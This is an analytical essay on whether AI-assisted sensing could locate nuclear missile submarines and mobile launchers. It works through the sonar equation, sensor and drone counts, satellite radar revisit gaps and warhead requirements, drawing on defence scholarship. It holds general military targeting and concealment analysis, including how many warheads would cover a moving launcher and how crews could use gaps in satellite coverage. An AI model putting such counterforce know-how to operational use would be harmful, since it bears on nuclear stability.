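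Yudkowsky's story applies only in part to finding a submarine, because a submarine's position differs from a law of physics. Picking out the square kilometre that holds a submarine, from a million square kilometres of sea, takes only 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is about a million. The flickering stars in the story delivered that much in twenty seconds, and military sensors collect vastly more. But the attacker needs 20 bits that depend on where the submarine is, and no amount of thought will supply them if the sensors have not recorded them. A submarine also soon leaves its square, so the attacker cannot study its position for decades, as the people in the story could study the unchanging laws of physics.

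### One launcher among ten thousand trucks

On land, the data often do show the launchers, since a satellite can photograph one in the open, but it is hard to distinguish from everything else on the roads. Suppose satellites photograph all of a country's 100 launchers and one million trucks, and a program correctly identifies 99% of the launchers but mistakes 1% of the trucks for launchers. It would report 99 launchers and about 10,000 trucks, so fewer than one report in a hundred would be right.

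Because there are 10,000 trucks for every launcher here, most reports of a launcher are false alarms even at 99% accuracy. People often take that figure to mean that each report is 99% certain to be correct, which would be roughly true if launchers were as common as trucks. Buff adds that false alarms use up a searcher's time and ammunition and eventually make the operators careless.

The program is still useful. It has cut the number of objects that need a closer look from a million to about 10,000. The attacker can also raise the threshold, and the Neyman–Pearson theory shows what that would cost. If the program gives each vehicle a score, and the scores of trucks and launchers follow bell curves of equal width, the options are:

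| Share of trucks reported | Launchers reported | Trucks reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 82 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 46 | 1 |

A commander who wants almost no false alarms must therefore accept missing more than half the launchers. A second look from another sensor can remove most false alarms while missing far fewer launchers. If the second sensor is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first's, about 98 launchers and 100 trucks remain on the list after both looks, and 97 launchers and one truck remain after a third. But the mistakes may not be independent. If 1,000 of the trucks are tankers that look like launchers to every sensor, all 1,000 stay on the list however often the attacker looks.

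Correct outside knowledge about an adversary's habits can help as much as an extra set of images. If analysts know that launchers never go more than a short drive from certain tunnels, and only 10,000 of the million trucks are in those areas, one look narrows the candidates to 99 launchers and 100 trucks.

A program may not be able to reach 99%. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?*, Loss and Johnson (2019) argued that a shortage of good data would keep AI well below the near-perfect performance that a disarming strike demands. Recognition programs learn from labelled examples, and there are few confirmed pictures of launchers but a great many of trucks. A program trained to be right as often as possible can do well by hardly ever reporting a launcher. In the example above, one that never reported any would be right about 99.99% of all vehicles. Adding artificial images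 of launchers would reduce the misses but increase the false alarms, because some real trucks would resemble the artificial launchers. Loss and Johnson also pointed out that a picture shows a vehicle's shape but not its purpose, so it may not reveal whether a missile carrier is a nuclear one.

Some of these objections are now weaker. Designers can count missed launchers and false alarms separately, so a program can't score well by ignoring launchers just because they are rare. Networks trained on large collections of general photographs can now learn a new type of object from a handful of examples, something Loss and Johnson thought the AI of 2019 could not do. This helps less with radar images, which are rare in such collections. China's parades, which Winter-Levy mentioned, also provide pictures of launchers, though mostly from street level rather than from above.

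Loss and Johnson's claim about computing power is weaker still. They warned that the demands on an AI grow exponentially as problems become more complex, and gave the example of finding the shortest route through 120 cities. They reckoned that trying every route would take longer than the age of the universe, even on a computer with as many processors as the universe has atoms. But in 1977 the mathematician Martin Grötschel found the shortest tour of 120 German cities without trying every route, using a method that rules out vast numbers of them at once. Although a better method can remove a limit on computing time, it cannot supply missing information.

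Kallenborn (2019), in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, replied that Loss and Johnson had judged the AI as if it worked alone. Spies, aircraft and drones can collect more training data, and he cited news reports of unidentified drones over the American submarine base at Bangor. People can check the program's reports against other images or send a drone for a closer look. They can also narrow the search using what they know of military doctrine and where a launcher or submarine was last seen. He conceded that such checks take time and that AI was unlikely to threaten hidden forces from day to day. But an attacker can choose when to strike, so he needs to know where everything is only for a short time.

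Kallenborn's reply is convincing about what a whole military could do, but most of his remedies involve collecting more data, so much of the argument about fixed data still holds. The data also gets older while it is being checked. If confirming that a radar image shows a launcher takes half an hour, the attacker loses the 30 minutes that instant analysis saved in the earlier example.

Published experiments tend to overstate how well recognition would work in the field. For decades the standard test for recognizing vehicles in radar images was MSTAR, a collection the American military made in the 1990s. Neural networks identify its ten main types of vehicle with over 99% accuracy when the test images come from nearly the same viewing angle as the training images. But each vehicle stood on its own patch of ground, and researchers found that a network could often identify the vehicle from the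 ground around it. In 2025 Chinese researchers released ATRNet-STAR, a more realistic test with more than 190,000 images of 40 types of vehicle in more varied surroundings.

Underwater sound recordings present the same problem. DeepShip, a widely used public collection, contains about 47 hours of recordings from 265 cargo ships, tankers, passenger ships and tugs. If short clips from the same recording appear in both the training set and the test set, a network can score well by recognising the recording, without learning what a tanker sounds like. A fair test uses ships that are not in the training set. Even then, success with merchant ships is weak evidence that a network could recognise missile submarines, which are much quieter and whose sounds navies do not publish.

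A shortage of examples makes a program hard to test as well as hard to train. If a program recognises every launcher in 300 independent test images, the attacker can be 95% confident only that it misses no more than about 1% of launchers. At a 1% miss rate, the chance of recognising all of 100 launchers is only 37%, by the same arithmetic as for destroying them. The attacker would need about 3,000 test images without a miss to show that the miss rate is below 0.1%, which would raise that chance to at least 90%. Those images would also have to resemble what the sensors would see on the day of the attack, when the crews would be trying to hide.

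## Finding submarines by sound

A program can recognise a submarine by its sound only if enough of that sound reaches a hydrophone. Naval engineers use the passive sonar equation to calculate whether it will. All its terms are in decibels, so they add and subtract:

SE = SL − TL − NL + AG − DT.

SE is the signal excess, the margin by which the signal exceeds what the listener needs. When SE is zero, the listener has about an even chance of detecting the submarine.

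The source level, SL, is the strength of the submarine's sound one metre away. The transmission loss, TL, is how much the sound weakens on its way to the listener, and NL is the level of ambient noise around the listener. The array gain, AG, comes from using many hydrophones together. A computer delays the signal from each one slightly, so that sound from a chosen direction adds up in step while noise from elsewhere mostly doesn't. In ideal conditions, 100 hydrophones give a gain of 20 dB. The detection threshold, DT, is the signal-to-noise ratio the listener needs to report a submarine without too many false alarms.

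Stefanick cites a Chinese source from the early 2000s that put the noise of China's Type 094 missile submarine at 120 dB. Underwater decibels use a different reference from decibels in air, so this is far quieter than 120 dB in air. Suppose the ambient noise is 70 dB, the array gain 20 dB and the detection threshold 10 dB. The sound can then lose 120 − 70 + 20 − 10 = 60 dB on its way to the listener before the chance of detection falls below 50%. A real calculation repeats this sum for each frequency, because both the submarine and the sea are louder at some frequencies than at others.

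| Term | What determines it | What better computation can change |
|---|---|---|
| Source level | The submarine's design, upkeep and speed | Nothing |
| Transmission loss | Distance, water temperature, depth, seabed | Not the loss itself, but a good model shows where to listen |
| Ambient noise | Weather, shipping, animals | It can subtract some noise from sources it can identify, such as a passing ship |
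| Array gain | The number and spacing of hydrophones | It can bring the array closer to its physical limit |
| Detection threshold | Tolerance for false alarms, listening time, knowledge of the signal | It can lower the threshold, up to the limits on any detector |

Computation therefore mainly affects the array gain and the detection threshold. Raising the array gain much further requires a longer array, which needs a bigger vessel or more careful towing. Stefanick adds that the moving sea puts sound out of phase along a very long array, so its gain is lower than the ideal.

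### How sound travels through the sea

In open water, sound spreads over an ever-larger sphere, and its power per square metre falls with the square of the distance. The loss is

TL = 20 × log₁₀ r,

where r is the distance in metres. A loss of 60 dB corresponds to 1 kilometre. Every doubling of the distance costs another 6 dB, so a processing gain of 6 dB doubles the range, here to 2 kilometres.

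However, sound trapped between the sea's surface and floor spreads more like a growing cylinder. The loss then rises by only 3 dB for each doubling of distance, so a gain of 6 dB quadruples the range. Absorption reduces the range gained. Seawater turns sound into heat at a fixed number of decibels per kilometre, roughly 1 dB at 10 kilohertz but less than a hundredth of that at 100 hertz. At 10 kilohertz, 6 dB of better processing would extend a 10-kilometre range by only about 3 kilometres, so long-range listening depends on low frequencies.

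Sound also bends towards water in which it travels more slowly. Its speed, about 1,500 metres a second, falls as the water gets colder and rises with pressure. In temperate oceans it reaches a minimum roughly a kilometre down, where the effect of rising pressure begins to outweigh that of cooling. Sound near that depth keeps bending back towards it from above and below, and can travel hundreds or thousands of kilometres without touching the surface or the seabed. Oceanographers call this layer the deep sound channel. Elsewhere the bending creates shadow zones, which little sound from a given source can reach. A submarine may be inaudible to a ship 10 kilometres away and audible to another at 50 kilometres, where the sound curves back up to the surface. A "detection range" of 10 kilometres is an average over these variations.

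The distance at which a submarine can be heard varies widely. In a Chinese naval study that Stefanick reproduces, researchers estimated how far American sensors could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a main exit from the East China Sea to the Pacific. An array towed behind a ship would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres and a fast one at 3 to 49. A much longer array on the seabed would detect a slow one at 5 to 63 kilometres and a fast one at 50 to 90. Stefanick reports that off Hainan, a small change in direction can change the transmission loss by 20 to 30 dB. In the deep South China Sea, ambient noise power can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. An AI that predicted these differences well could sometimes gain more by choosing where to listen than by improving the detector.

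Climate change could also make submarines harder to detect in some waters. Gilli and colleagues (2024), in *Climate Change and Military Power*, simulated transmission loss for 1970–1999 and 2070–2099 in six areas of the North Atlantic and western Pacific. They found detection could become much harder beyond the Bay of Biscay and moderately harder in the Greenland Sea, the Sea of Japan and the Philippine Sea. The changes were small near Tenerife and in the South China Sea. The simulations varied only temperature and salinity, so they do not account for future changes in noise or sonar. Environmental Health News' *Warming oceans could help submarines hide better from sonar detection* explains that warmer surface water bends sound down into cooler layers, away from distant listeners.

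### How many sensors an ocean needs

Suppose an adversary's missile submarines may be anywhere in 10 million square kilometres of ocean, about the area of Canada. American submarines have several times as much room. A fixed sensor with a range of 10 kilometres covers 314 square kilometres, so the attacker needs about 32,000 sensors, or about 8,000 if the range is 20 kilometres. Leaving no gaps would take about a fifth more in each case, because the circles the sensors cover would have to overlap.

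Fewer searchers are needed if they move. A vessel that travels at 18.5 kilometres an hour (10 knots) with a sweep width of 20 kilometres covers 8,880 square kilometres a day. By Koopman's law, a 90% chance of detecting a given submarine within a day requires sweeping 2.3 times the search area, which takes about 2,600 such vessels. The United States had 50 attack submarines in total in 2022, according to Stefanick.

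The sonar equation shows how far computation could reduce these numbers, if sound spreads as a sphere:

| Processing gain | Range | Fixed sensors | Moving searchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 km | 32,000 | 2,600 |
| 3 dB | 14 km | 16,000 | 1,800 |
| 6 dB | 20 km | 8,000 | 1,300 |
| 10 dB | 32 km | 3,200 | 820 |
| 20 dB | 100 km | 320 | 260 |

The number of fixed sensors needed falls with the square of their detection range, because each one covers a circle, while the number of moving searchers falls only in proportion to range. Software that provided a gain of 6 dB would therefore replace a large amount of hardware, cutting the fixed sensors needed from 32,000 to 8,000, but the attacker would still have to build, lay and protect those 8,000. The starting range matters just as much. If a sensor could hear the submarine only 1 kilometre away, as in the first example, the attacker would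 need about 3.2 million fixed sensors, and even with a gain of 20 dB he would need 32,000.

### How many decibels AI might add

Sanchez found that only AI processing of passive sonar improves detection, and he called the improvement "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

That fits the equation, in which AI cannot change the source level or the transmission loss. Stefanick reaches a similar view from the physics of detection. He expects research to keep improving signal processing, but probably not enough to make up for quieter submarines, and he thinks passive sonar ranges have been shrinking despite better processing.

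Neither of them proves that no program could achieve a large gain. An AI might achieve one by predicting the drift in the sound's phase well enough to keep long recordings in step. Over 1,000 samples, this would gain up to 15 dB more than adding up the power alone, enough to cut the 32,000 sensors to about 1,000. However, existing sonars already capture an unknown part of those 15 dB, and a captain could spoil the prediction by slightly changing speed. Sanchez's term "evolutionary" therefore fits the methods now under discussion better than it fits the most that any intelligence could achieve.

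### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

The United States was once fairly good at finding Soviet submarines by sound. According to Gilli and colleagues, it began laying hydrophones at strategic points on the ocean floor in the 1950s to listen for them. The network, SOSUS, used the deep sound channel. Early Soviet nuclear submarines were noisy, and their machinery produced steady tones at particular frequencies, which helped operators ashore pick them out from the background and often tell one type from another. A distant array gave only a rough position, so patrol aircraft then dropped buoys with hydrophones to narrow it down, or an American attack submarine moved in and followed the Soviet one.

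Attack submarines could also wait outside Soviet ports. Stefanick quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled that an attack submarine followed each Soviet missile submarine at sea and that the navy could "do a body count and know exactly where they were". This is one officer's recollection, which outsiders cannot check against the navy's records. But the navy did have the vessels to do this. It had 96 attack submarines in 1985, almost twice as many as in 2022.

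The advantage faded as Soviet submarines became quieter. Public estimates suggest that Soviet designers cut the noise of their nuclear submarines by 30 dB or more between the 1960s and the end of the Cold War. A 30 dB cut reduces the detection range by a factor of 32 if sound spreads as a sphere, and 1,000 if it spreads as a cylinder. *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?*, published by the Washington defence think tank CSBA, reports that the US Navy responded in the 1980s by sending attack submarines into the waters near Russia where the missile submarines patrolled. This led the Soviet navy to keep its best attack submarines at home as guards. But the approach would have failed if the Soviet Union had built dozens of quiet attack submarines, so the US Navy began to move away from passive sonar.

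The navy turned to active sonar, which sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so a submarine can't avoid detection just by being quiet. According to the Naval Submarine League, the navy eventually installed low-frequency active sonar on its surveillance ships, but the effort lost its urgency when the Soviet Union collapsed. Because the sound has to travel out and back, doubling the range requires a 12 dB improvement, and 6 dB of better processing extends it by only 41%. A submarine can also usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the sonar can detect the submarine. Placing silent receivers far from the transmitter reduces this problem, but the pulse still reveals that a search is under way.

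In the 1980s, Soviet submarines quietened by more than improvements in American signal processing could offset, so the US Navy had to look for different hardware. Stefanick considers it very unlikely that the United States will regain its old acoustic advantage over Russia or China. An American general told Congress in 2021 that Russia's newest attack submarine was nearly as quiet as American ones. China's missile submarines seem to be noisier, but James Fanell, a retired naval intelligence officer, testified in 2018 that the United States could not be highly certain of finding them once a crisis had begun.

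Cote (2019) notes that there have always been periods of fear, or hope, that new technology would make the oceans transparent, and considers the current fears unfounded, "at least from a US perspective". That qualification is important because Soviet and American missile submarines used the same ocean in the 1970s, but only the Soviet ones were easy to follow.

### Detection is not tracking

A detection locates a submarine only at that moment, though people often count it as continuous tracking. The 32,000 fixed sensors in the example above would track submarines continuously, because a submarine leaving one sensor's circle would enter another's. The 2,600 moving searchers would have a 90% chance of one contact with each submarine during the day, but ten hours after that contact a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of 31,000 square kilometres. To track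 it, a searcher must stay with it or find it again before that area grows too large.

An attacker who wants to destroy a whole fleet must also keep track of every submarine at the same time. Suppose each follower has a 99% chance of keeping contact through any given day. The chance of following one submarine for 30 days without a break is then 74%, and the chance of doing so for all ten submarines in a fleet of ten is 5%. The attacker may find some of the lost submarines again, but he cannot be sure of having contact with all ten on the day he wants to strike.

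Even making first contact with missile submarines could take months. In Stefanick's example, ten American attack submarines search 3 million square kilometres of Russian or Chinese home waters for five missile submarines. Each searcher hears everything within 10 kilometres, moves at 10 kilometres an hour, has no false alarms and meets no opposition. The attacker also knows the boundaries of each missile submarine's patrol area. If the missile submarines stayed still, the search would take 63 days. If they moved about, it would take about 180 days to reach a 95% chance of detecting each one, and the chance of having detected all five by then would be 77%. Doubling the sonar's range would halve these times.

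Geography can make first contact far easier. The Miyako Strait is about 250 kilometres wide, so 13 sensors with a range of 10 kilometres could form a line across it, or 25 sensors with a range of 5 kilometres. A submarine's home port is narrower still. An attacker who detects submarines there avoids searching the open ocean, as the US Navy did in the Cold War. This is the best argument that some countries' submarines are more vulnerable than the totals for an entire ocean suggest. But it applies only to submarines that have to pass such a point, and a missile submarine doesn't have to if its weapons can reach their targets from home waters. The attacker also has to follow the submarine after it crosses the line.

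A submarine trailing another with passive sonar has to keep manoeuvring to work out the distance to its target, so it should be faster than the target and quiet at that speed. American submarines had both advantages over many Soviet ones. Stefanick writes that covert trailing over a long period is unreliable without these advantages.

An attacker can also track submarines by combining contacts from many separate sensors. A program must decide which contacts belong to the same submarine, and false alarms can line up by chance and look like a real submarine's path. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that above a certain density of false alarms, which depends on the system, a tracking program can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. A more intelligent program might tolerate a higher density of false alarms than today's programs before losing its targets, but beyond that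 limit the attacker would need better sensors or more frequent contacts.

### Drones that follow submarines

If there are too few attack submarines to follow every target, underwater drones are the obvious substitute. AI could help them a great deal, because a drone far from base has to avoid reefs and fishing nets, cope with currents and identify sounds without human help.

Greater intelligence cannot give underwater drones unlimited energy. Stefanick reports a Chinese study of a large American drone with a hypothetical hydrogen-and-oxygen power supply. The drone could travel 560 kilometres at 19 kilometres an hour, or 2,780 kilometres at half that speed, which would take about 12 days. A missile submarine often stays at sea for more than two months. Diesel engines would extend the drone's range but make it noisy, and the noise would also interfere with its sonar. A small nuclear reactor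 would give it enough endurance, but Stefanick expects a sufficiently quiet nuclear-powered drone to cost almost as much as an attack submarine.

The drones would therefore have to work in relays. Stefanick assumes that a drone can call its replacement by sound from at most 10 kilometres away, which he considers generous, since a call that carries so far would probably alert the submarine. Nobody can predict where the handover will happen, so a replacement must be waiting within 10 kilometres of every point. Covering 10 million square kilometres on a 10-kilometre grid takes about 100,000 drones, with many more in transit or under repair. This number depends on the range of covert communication rather than on how far a drone can travel, and doubling that communication range to 20 kilometres would cut the number on the grid to 25,000.

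His figure of 100,000 drones depends heavily on the assumption that they signal each other by sound. The follower might need less help nearby if it could instead release small buoys that reported its position to a satellite without revealing the follower itself. If it requested a replacement two days before its energy ran out, a drone moving at 9 kilometres an hour could catch a submarine moving at 5 from almost 200 kilometres away, whichever way the submarine turned. Roughly a hundred waiting drones could then cover the same ocean, so a clever planner might find a design that needs far fewer than 100,000. The planner would still need drones that could follow a submarine closely for days without losing it or being heard, which Stefanick thinks unlikely for the next decade or two.

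Computation can also help drones work with limited underwater communication. Sound takes nearly seven seconds to travel 10 kilometres through water, and an acoustic link carries very little data compared with radio. A drone with good enough software can analyse its own recordings and send only a short report of what it heard, where and when. This reduces the data sent by many orders of magnitude, but it discards faint signals that would have added up to a detection if a central computer had received all the raw recordings. Maritime Magazines' *Chirps, Clicks, and Neural Nets* describes research on AI that adapts the power, timing and form of underwater messages to the conditions, and on signals that imitate marine animals so that an eavesdropper ignores them. Jones and Victor are right that physics limits networks of underwater devices at any given level of secrecy and power, but engineers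 may not have reached that limit.

Existing drones are far from such a fleet. O'Connor reports that in July 2026 American government auditors found the Orca, a very large drone made by Boeing, to be about five years behind schedule. Jones told him that the United States has no major operational programme for large underwater drones. China displayed two very large models at a parade in September 2025, but Jones said outsiders cannot tell whether they are operational or "a form of misdirection".

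### Seabed networks and the forecast of transparent oceans

A sensor on the seabed needs no propulsion, and a cable can supply it with power and carry its recordings ashore. China is building such networks. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) told a congressional commission that China was partway through arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea military power since the Cold War. ThreatBeat's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes a planned web of five layers, meant to track submarines continuously and in real time over vast areas. *Undersea sensor net to turn the ocean transparent*, an account reposted by Salisbury CND, describes seabed sensors as the backbone of the web. Uncrewed surface vessels pick up slow acoustic messages from below and relay them by satellite, which avoids much of the communication problem wherever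 China can keep those vessels safe.

According to Asia Times, Chinese articles claim that such a system could reduce the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5%. By Koopman's law, a random search with a coverage of 3 would leave 5% of submarines undetected, so the claim could be true for a small enough sea and a long enough search, but it means little without the area and duration. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, point out that the system would need many layers of connected active and passive sensors and probably a lot of data on the sounds of the submarines it was looking for.

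China's budget is another rough check on how much water its sensors could cover. Stefanick quotes a report that in 2017 China planned to spend more than 2 billion renminbi, about $300 million, over five years on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. He assumes that Chinese missile submarines use about 3 million square kilometres of water. Covering that area would take nearly 10,000 sensors with a 10-kilometre range, and the budget would allow about $31,000 for each, including cable and installation. That seems far too little, so the plan probably covered only selected passages and approaches. China may have spent more since then.

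These networks are easiest to build close to home, where they mainly threaten foreign attack submarines. Russia has its own system in the Arctic, with listening stations up to 160 kilometres from the coast. Stefanick therefore expects the same sensors to protect Russian and Chinese missile submarines sooner than they expose American ones, which can stay in the open ocean and don't need to enter the South China Sea.

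David Stupples, an engineer at City St George's, University of London, expects the change to reach the open ocean as well. He forecasts that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s, about two decades earlier than the Australian National University's estimate. His case rests partly on non-acoustic sensors such as quantum magnetometers, but he also proposes using ordinary undersea telecommunications cables as microphones. An instrument on shore sends laser pulses down the optical fibre, and tiny flaws in the glass scatter some of the light back. Sound stretches the fibre slightly, which changes the returning light, so a computer can treat every few metres of cable as a separate sensor.

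Computation would give existing data cables a new use, detecting submarines. The world already has more than a million kilometres of cable, and if a cable could detect a submarine 5 kilometres away on either side, a million kilometres would cover 10 million square kilometres. But most cables follow a few busy routes, often side by side. The usual instruments can read only about the first 100 kilometres from shore, which would cover no more area than three of the fixed sensors in the earlier example. A range of 5 kilometres is also optimistic for a quiet missile submarine, since engineers design the cables to carry data and to be insensitive to vibrations.

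Bryan Clark, a former submariner at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, makes a stronger argument for the searchers. He points to progress in signal processing, acoustic modelling and low-frequency active sonar. In *Rewriting the Rules of Submarine Stealth* (2024), he also warns that quieting is approaching its physical limits and that further reductions in noise would be too expensive for industry to deliver. During the Cold War, listeners improved their processing while designers made submarines quieter, and the designers won. If quieting stops while processing keeps improving, searchers will keep whatever decibels they gain from AI.

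Stefanick agrees that further quieting will bring little, but partly because submarines are already so quiet against the noise of the sea. A searcher who gains 6 dB against such a submarine may extend his detection range from 1 kilometre to 2, which makes little difference in an ocean. Clark's earlier claims also suggest some caution about how soon detection will improve. Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2015) reports that he was already arguing that low-frequency sonar and big-data computing were making submarines much easier to detect. Eleven years later, Sanchez still found only incremental gains. This does not refute Clark, because navies would keep a breakthrough secret and his best examples concern submarines near a hostile coast, not missile submarines in mid-ocean.

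## Watching mobile launchers from space

Radar can detect a truck from a thousand kilometres away, but no sonar could detect a quiet submarine at that distance. The attacker's difficulty on land is keeping the truck in view, because a satellite in low orbit soon passes out of range and the truck can hide before the next one arrives.

### Height, width and sharpness

A satellite at an altitude of 1,000 kilometres circles the Earth in about 105 minutes. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, calculated that a radar at that height could watch one spot for about 13 minutes before another satellite had to take over.

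A higher satellite sees more of the Earth and keeps each place in view for longer, but its radar needs more power. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Alternatives for Military Space Radar* (2007), the area a radar can search for moving vehicles in a given time falls with the square of its distance from them. To search the same area as quickly, a radar at 10,000 kilometres would therefore need 100 times the power or antenna area of one at 1,000 kilometres. An orbit tilted 60 degrees to the equator gives a better view of the far north than a less tilted one, but a poorer view of the tropics.

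Designers must also choose between a wide view and a sharp one. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, describe two fleets of camera satellites that the company Planet operates. More than 150 small satellites photograph the whole Earth every day at a resolution of 4 metres, so details closer together than that merge. Another 21 satellites have a resolution of half a metre and can photograph a target about six times a day, but someone has to choose the target. Li estimates that the launcher for China's DF-31 intercontinental missile is 18 metres long and 2.5 metres wide. It would measure 36 pixels by 5 in the sharper pictures, but in the wide ones it would be four or five pixels long and less than one wide, much like any other large lorry.

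### What each kind of radar misses

Cameras can't see through cloud, and ordinary ones can't see at night, so an attacker who wants to watch launchers continuously needs radar. A radar with a 10-metre antenna and a 3-centimetre wavelength has a beam about 3 kilometres wide at a distance of 1,000 kilometres, far too wide to pick out a truck. Synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) solves this by recording echoes as the satellite flies and combining them as if a single enormous antenna had received them. Along the direction of flight,

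resolution = wavelength × distance ÷ (2 × length of path flown).

To image a target 1,000 kilometres away at a resolution of 1 metre, a radar satellite must collect data over 15 kilometres of flight, which takes about two seconds. A resolution of 30 centimetres requires 50 kilometres, or about seven seconds, and the radar must stay pointed at the same small area throughout.

The method assumes the target stands still. A truck driving towards the satellite at 20 kilometres an hour would appear about 750 metres from its true position, often as a smear.

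Moving-target radar detects vehicles by their motion. An approaching truck returns an echo at a slightly higher frequency than the ground around it, and software removes the ground echoes. But the satellite passes over the ground at about 24,000 kilometres an hour, which spreads the ground echoes over a wide range of frequencies and can hide a slow truck. The Congressional Budget Office concluded that with a 40-square-metre antenna, the software would have to work close to its theoretical best to detect vehicles slower than about 32 kilometres an hour. Better computation could therefore help a great deal, although a larger antenna would make the task easier.

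Moving-target radar shows a vehicle as a dot on a map, so a launcher is hard to tell from a bus, and it loses any vehicle that stops. An attacker would need to follow the launcher with moving-target radar while it drives and switch to imaging radar when it parks.

Neither radar can see through a hill or into a tunnel. Li calculated how well buildings would hide a launcher 3.1 metres high and 2.5 metres wide, driving 3 metres from a row of 10-metre buildings. If θ is the lowest angle above the horizon from which the satellite can see it,

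tan θ = (10 − 3.1) ÷ (2.5 + 3),

so θ is 51 degrees. Moving-target radar is also blind when the satellite is more than 70 degrees above the horizon, because the ground's echo then overwhelms it. That leaves only the angles between 51 and 70 degrees, which Li counts as less than a one-in-four chance of seeing the launcher. Trees on both sides of the road would hide it almost completely from the short wavelengths that give sharp images. Longer wavelengths pass through leaves better but give coarser images.

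The radar can also lose a launcher on an open road. It measures only speed towards or away from the satellite, so it can't detect a launcher driving almost at right angles to its line of sight. In Li's example, the launcher disappears for 36 to 100 seconds and travels 200 to 560 metres in that time. The operators would easily find it again on an empty road, but at a busy junction they might not know which vehicle they had been following.

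### From the number of satellites to the gaps between them

The time between looks follows from the number of satellites and the area that each can see. Li's satellite can see a circle with a radius of about 2,450 kilometres, or 3.6% of the Earth's surface. An average place therefore has it in view for 3.6% of the day, which is 52 minutes. A pass directly overhead lasts 13 minutes, but most passes are off to one side, and the average is about 10 minutes. Each satellite thus makes about 5.2 passes a day over a given place, and with N satellites the average revisit time is

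1,440 ÷ (5.2 × N) minutes.

If the passes come at random times, some overlap, which leaves gaps elsewhere. The share of the day with no satellite in view is then exp(−0.036N), which has the same form as Koopman's law for random search, and the average gap is as long as the average revisit time.

| Satellites | Passes a day | Share of the day unwatched | Average gap | Distance a launcher covers in that gap at 40 km/h |
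|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 | 83% | 55 min | 37 km |
| 9 | 47 | 72% | 31 min | 21 km |
| 21 | 109 | 47% | 13 min | 9 km |
| 50 | 260 | 16% | 6 min | 4 km |
| 100 | 520 | 3% | 3 min | 2 km |

Real operators can do better than this because they space their satellites deliberately and favour the latitudes that interest them, but the estimate is not far off. Multiplying the unwatched share by the average gap gives the average wait to see a chosen place, which is 46 minutes with 5 satellites and 6 minutes with 21. The Congressional Budget Office found waits of about 45 minutes and less than 7 minutes for 1-metre-resolution images.

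Suppose good hiding places lie 10 kilometres apart, so a launcher needs 15 minutes to drive from one to the next. Its crew can predict the satellites' orbits and wait for a gap in coverage long enough to make the drive. The random-timing estimate gives about 16 such gaps a day with 21 satellites, about three a day with 50, and about one every two weeks with 100.

The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example*, a plan for research on tracking launchers, also says that gaps in coverage of tens of minutes let launchers move tens of kilometres unseen. An attacker who loses a launcher cannot find it again until it can no longer stay hidden. The attacker also has to track the whole force for days or weeks, in all weather, because some launchers will be out of sight when the attacker decides whether to strike.

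Townsend (2021), in *The Remote Sensing Revolution Threat*, expected that satellites would soon observe military forces almost in real time, anywhere and under any conditions. Enough satellites could come close to this for launchers in the open, but they could not see launchers inside tunnels.

### Why the published models disagree

In the first of the two parts of Li's model, the United States knows where all 20 Chinese launchers are when it fires, and its submarine-launched missiles take 14 minutes to arrive. In that time, a launcher moving at v kilometres an hour can reach any road within 0.23v kilometres. Li assumes that one 100-kiloton warhead destroys launchers within about 2.9 kilometres, and that China has its average density of roads. The attacker then needs 0.0049v² warheads for each launcher, or 8 at 40 kilometres an hour. Where roads are so dense that the attacker must cover the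 whole area the launcher could have reached, it needs 16. Destroying all 20 launchers would take at most 320 warheads, which the United States could easily spare. Li concludes that movement alone does not protect the launchers, so they must also avoid being found.

In the second part, Li examines whether 21 radar satellites could follow launchers that change hiding places in peacetime, in weather that cameras cannot see through. Li finds that they could not if the crews took simple precautions, such as using tree-lined roads and turning at busy junctions. Flat-sided covers would make tracking harder by reflecting radar waves away from the satellite. If the covers cut the launcher's radar echo to a fifth, the attacker would need 50 satellites for the same coverage, and 200 if they cut it to a fiftieth. Li favours the attacker in one respect by assuming that the radar can detect vehicles moving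 as slowly as 2.4 kilometres an hour.

Lieber and Press (2017) are much more pessimistic about hiding. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, they argue that technological advances are undermining states' ability to conceal their nuclear forces, and they use North Korea to show how radar satellites and drones could search a country's roads for launchers. The Stanton proposal cites them among those who probably underestimate how many satellites tracking requires.

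North Korea is an unusually favourable case for the attacker. It covers about 120,000 square kilometres, while China is 80 times as large and Russia 140 times. A satellite that images a strip 50 kilometres wide at 7 kilometres a second would need to run its radar for about six minutes to image an area the size of North Korea, nearly eight hours for China and almost 14 for Russia. The satellites the Congressional Budget Office considered could run their radars at full power for only 30 minutes of each orbit. Radar aircraft and drones off North Korea's coasts and south of its border can also see well into the country and fill gaps between satellites, but much of China and Russia lies far beyond their reach. The Congressional Budget Office concluded that without such aircraft, even 21 satellites would leave gaps too long for tracking individual vehicles.

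Satellites that might expose North Korea's launchers would have more difficulty with Russian or Chinese ones, because they would have to search a larger area for more targets without help from aircraft. China now has roughly 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles, five times as many as Li assumed. Even if satellites had located every launcher, attacking them with 16 warheads each would take about 1,600 warheads, nearly as many as the United States' entire deployed strategic force. Finding North Korea's launchers may also be harder than it looks. The arms-control specialist Jeffrey Lewis, quoted by Inside Science, questioned whether the United States could combine so much satellite data reliably and deliver the result in time.

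The comparison of areas exaggerates the difference between Russia and North Korea, though. If Russia's launchers stayed within 150 kilometres of their seven or so bases, the attacker would have to watch about 500,000 square kilometres, or 3% of the country. That is still four times the area of North Korea, and aircraft could not reach most of it.

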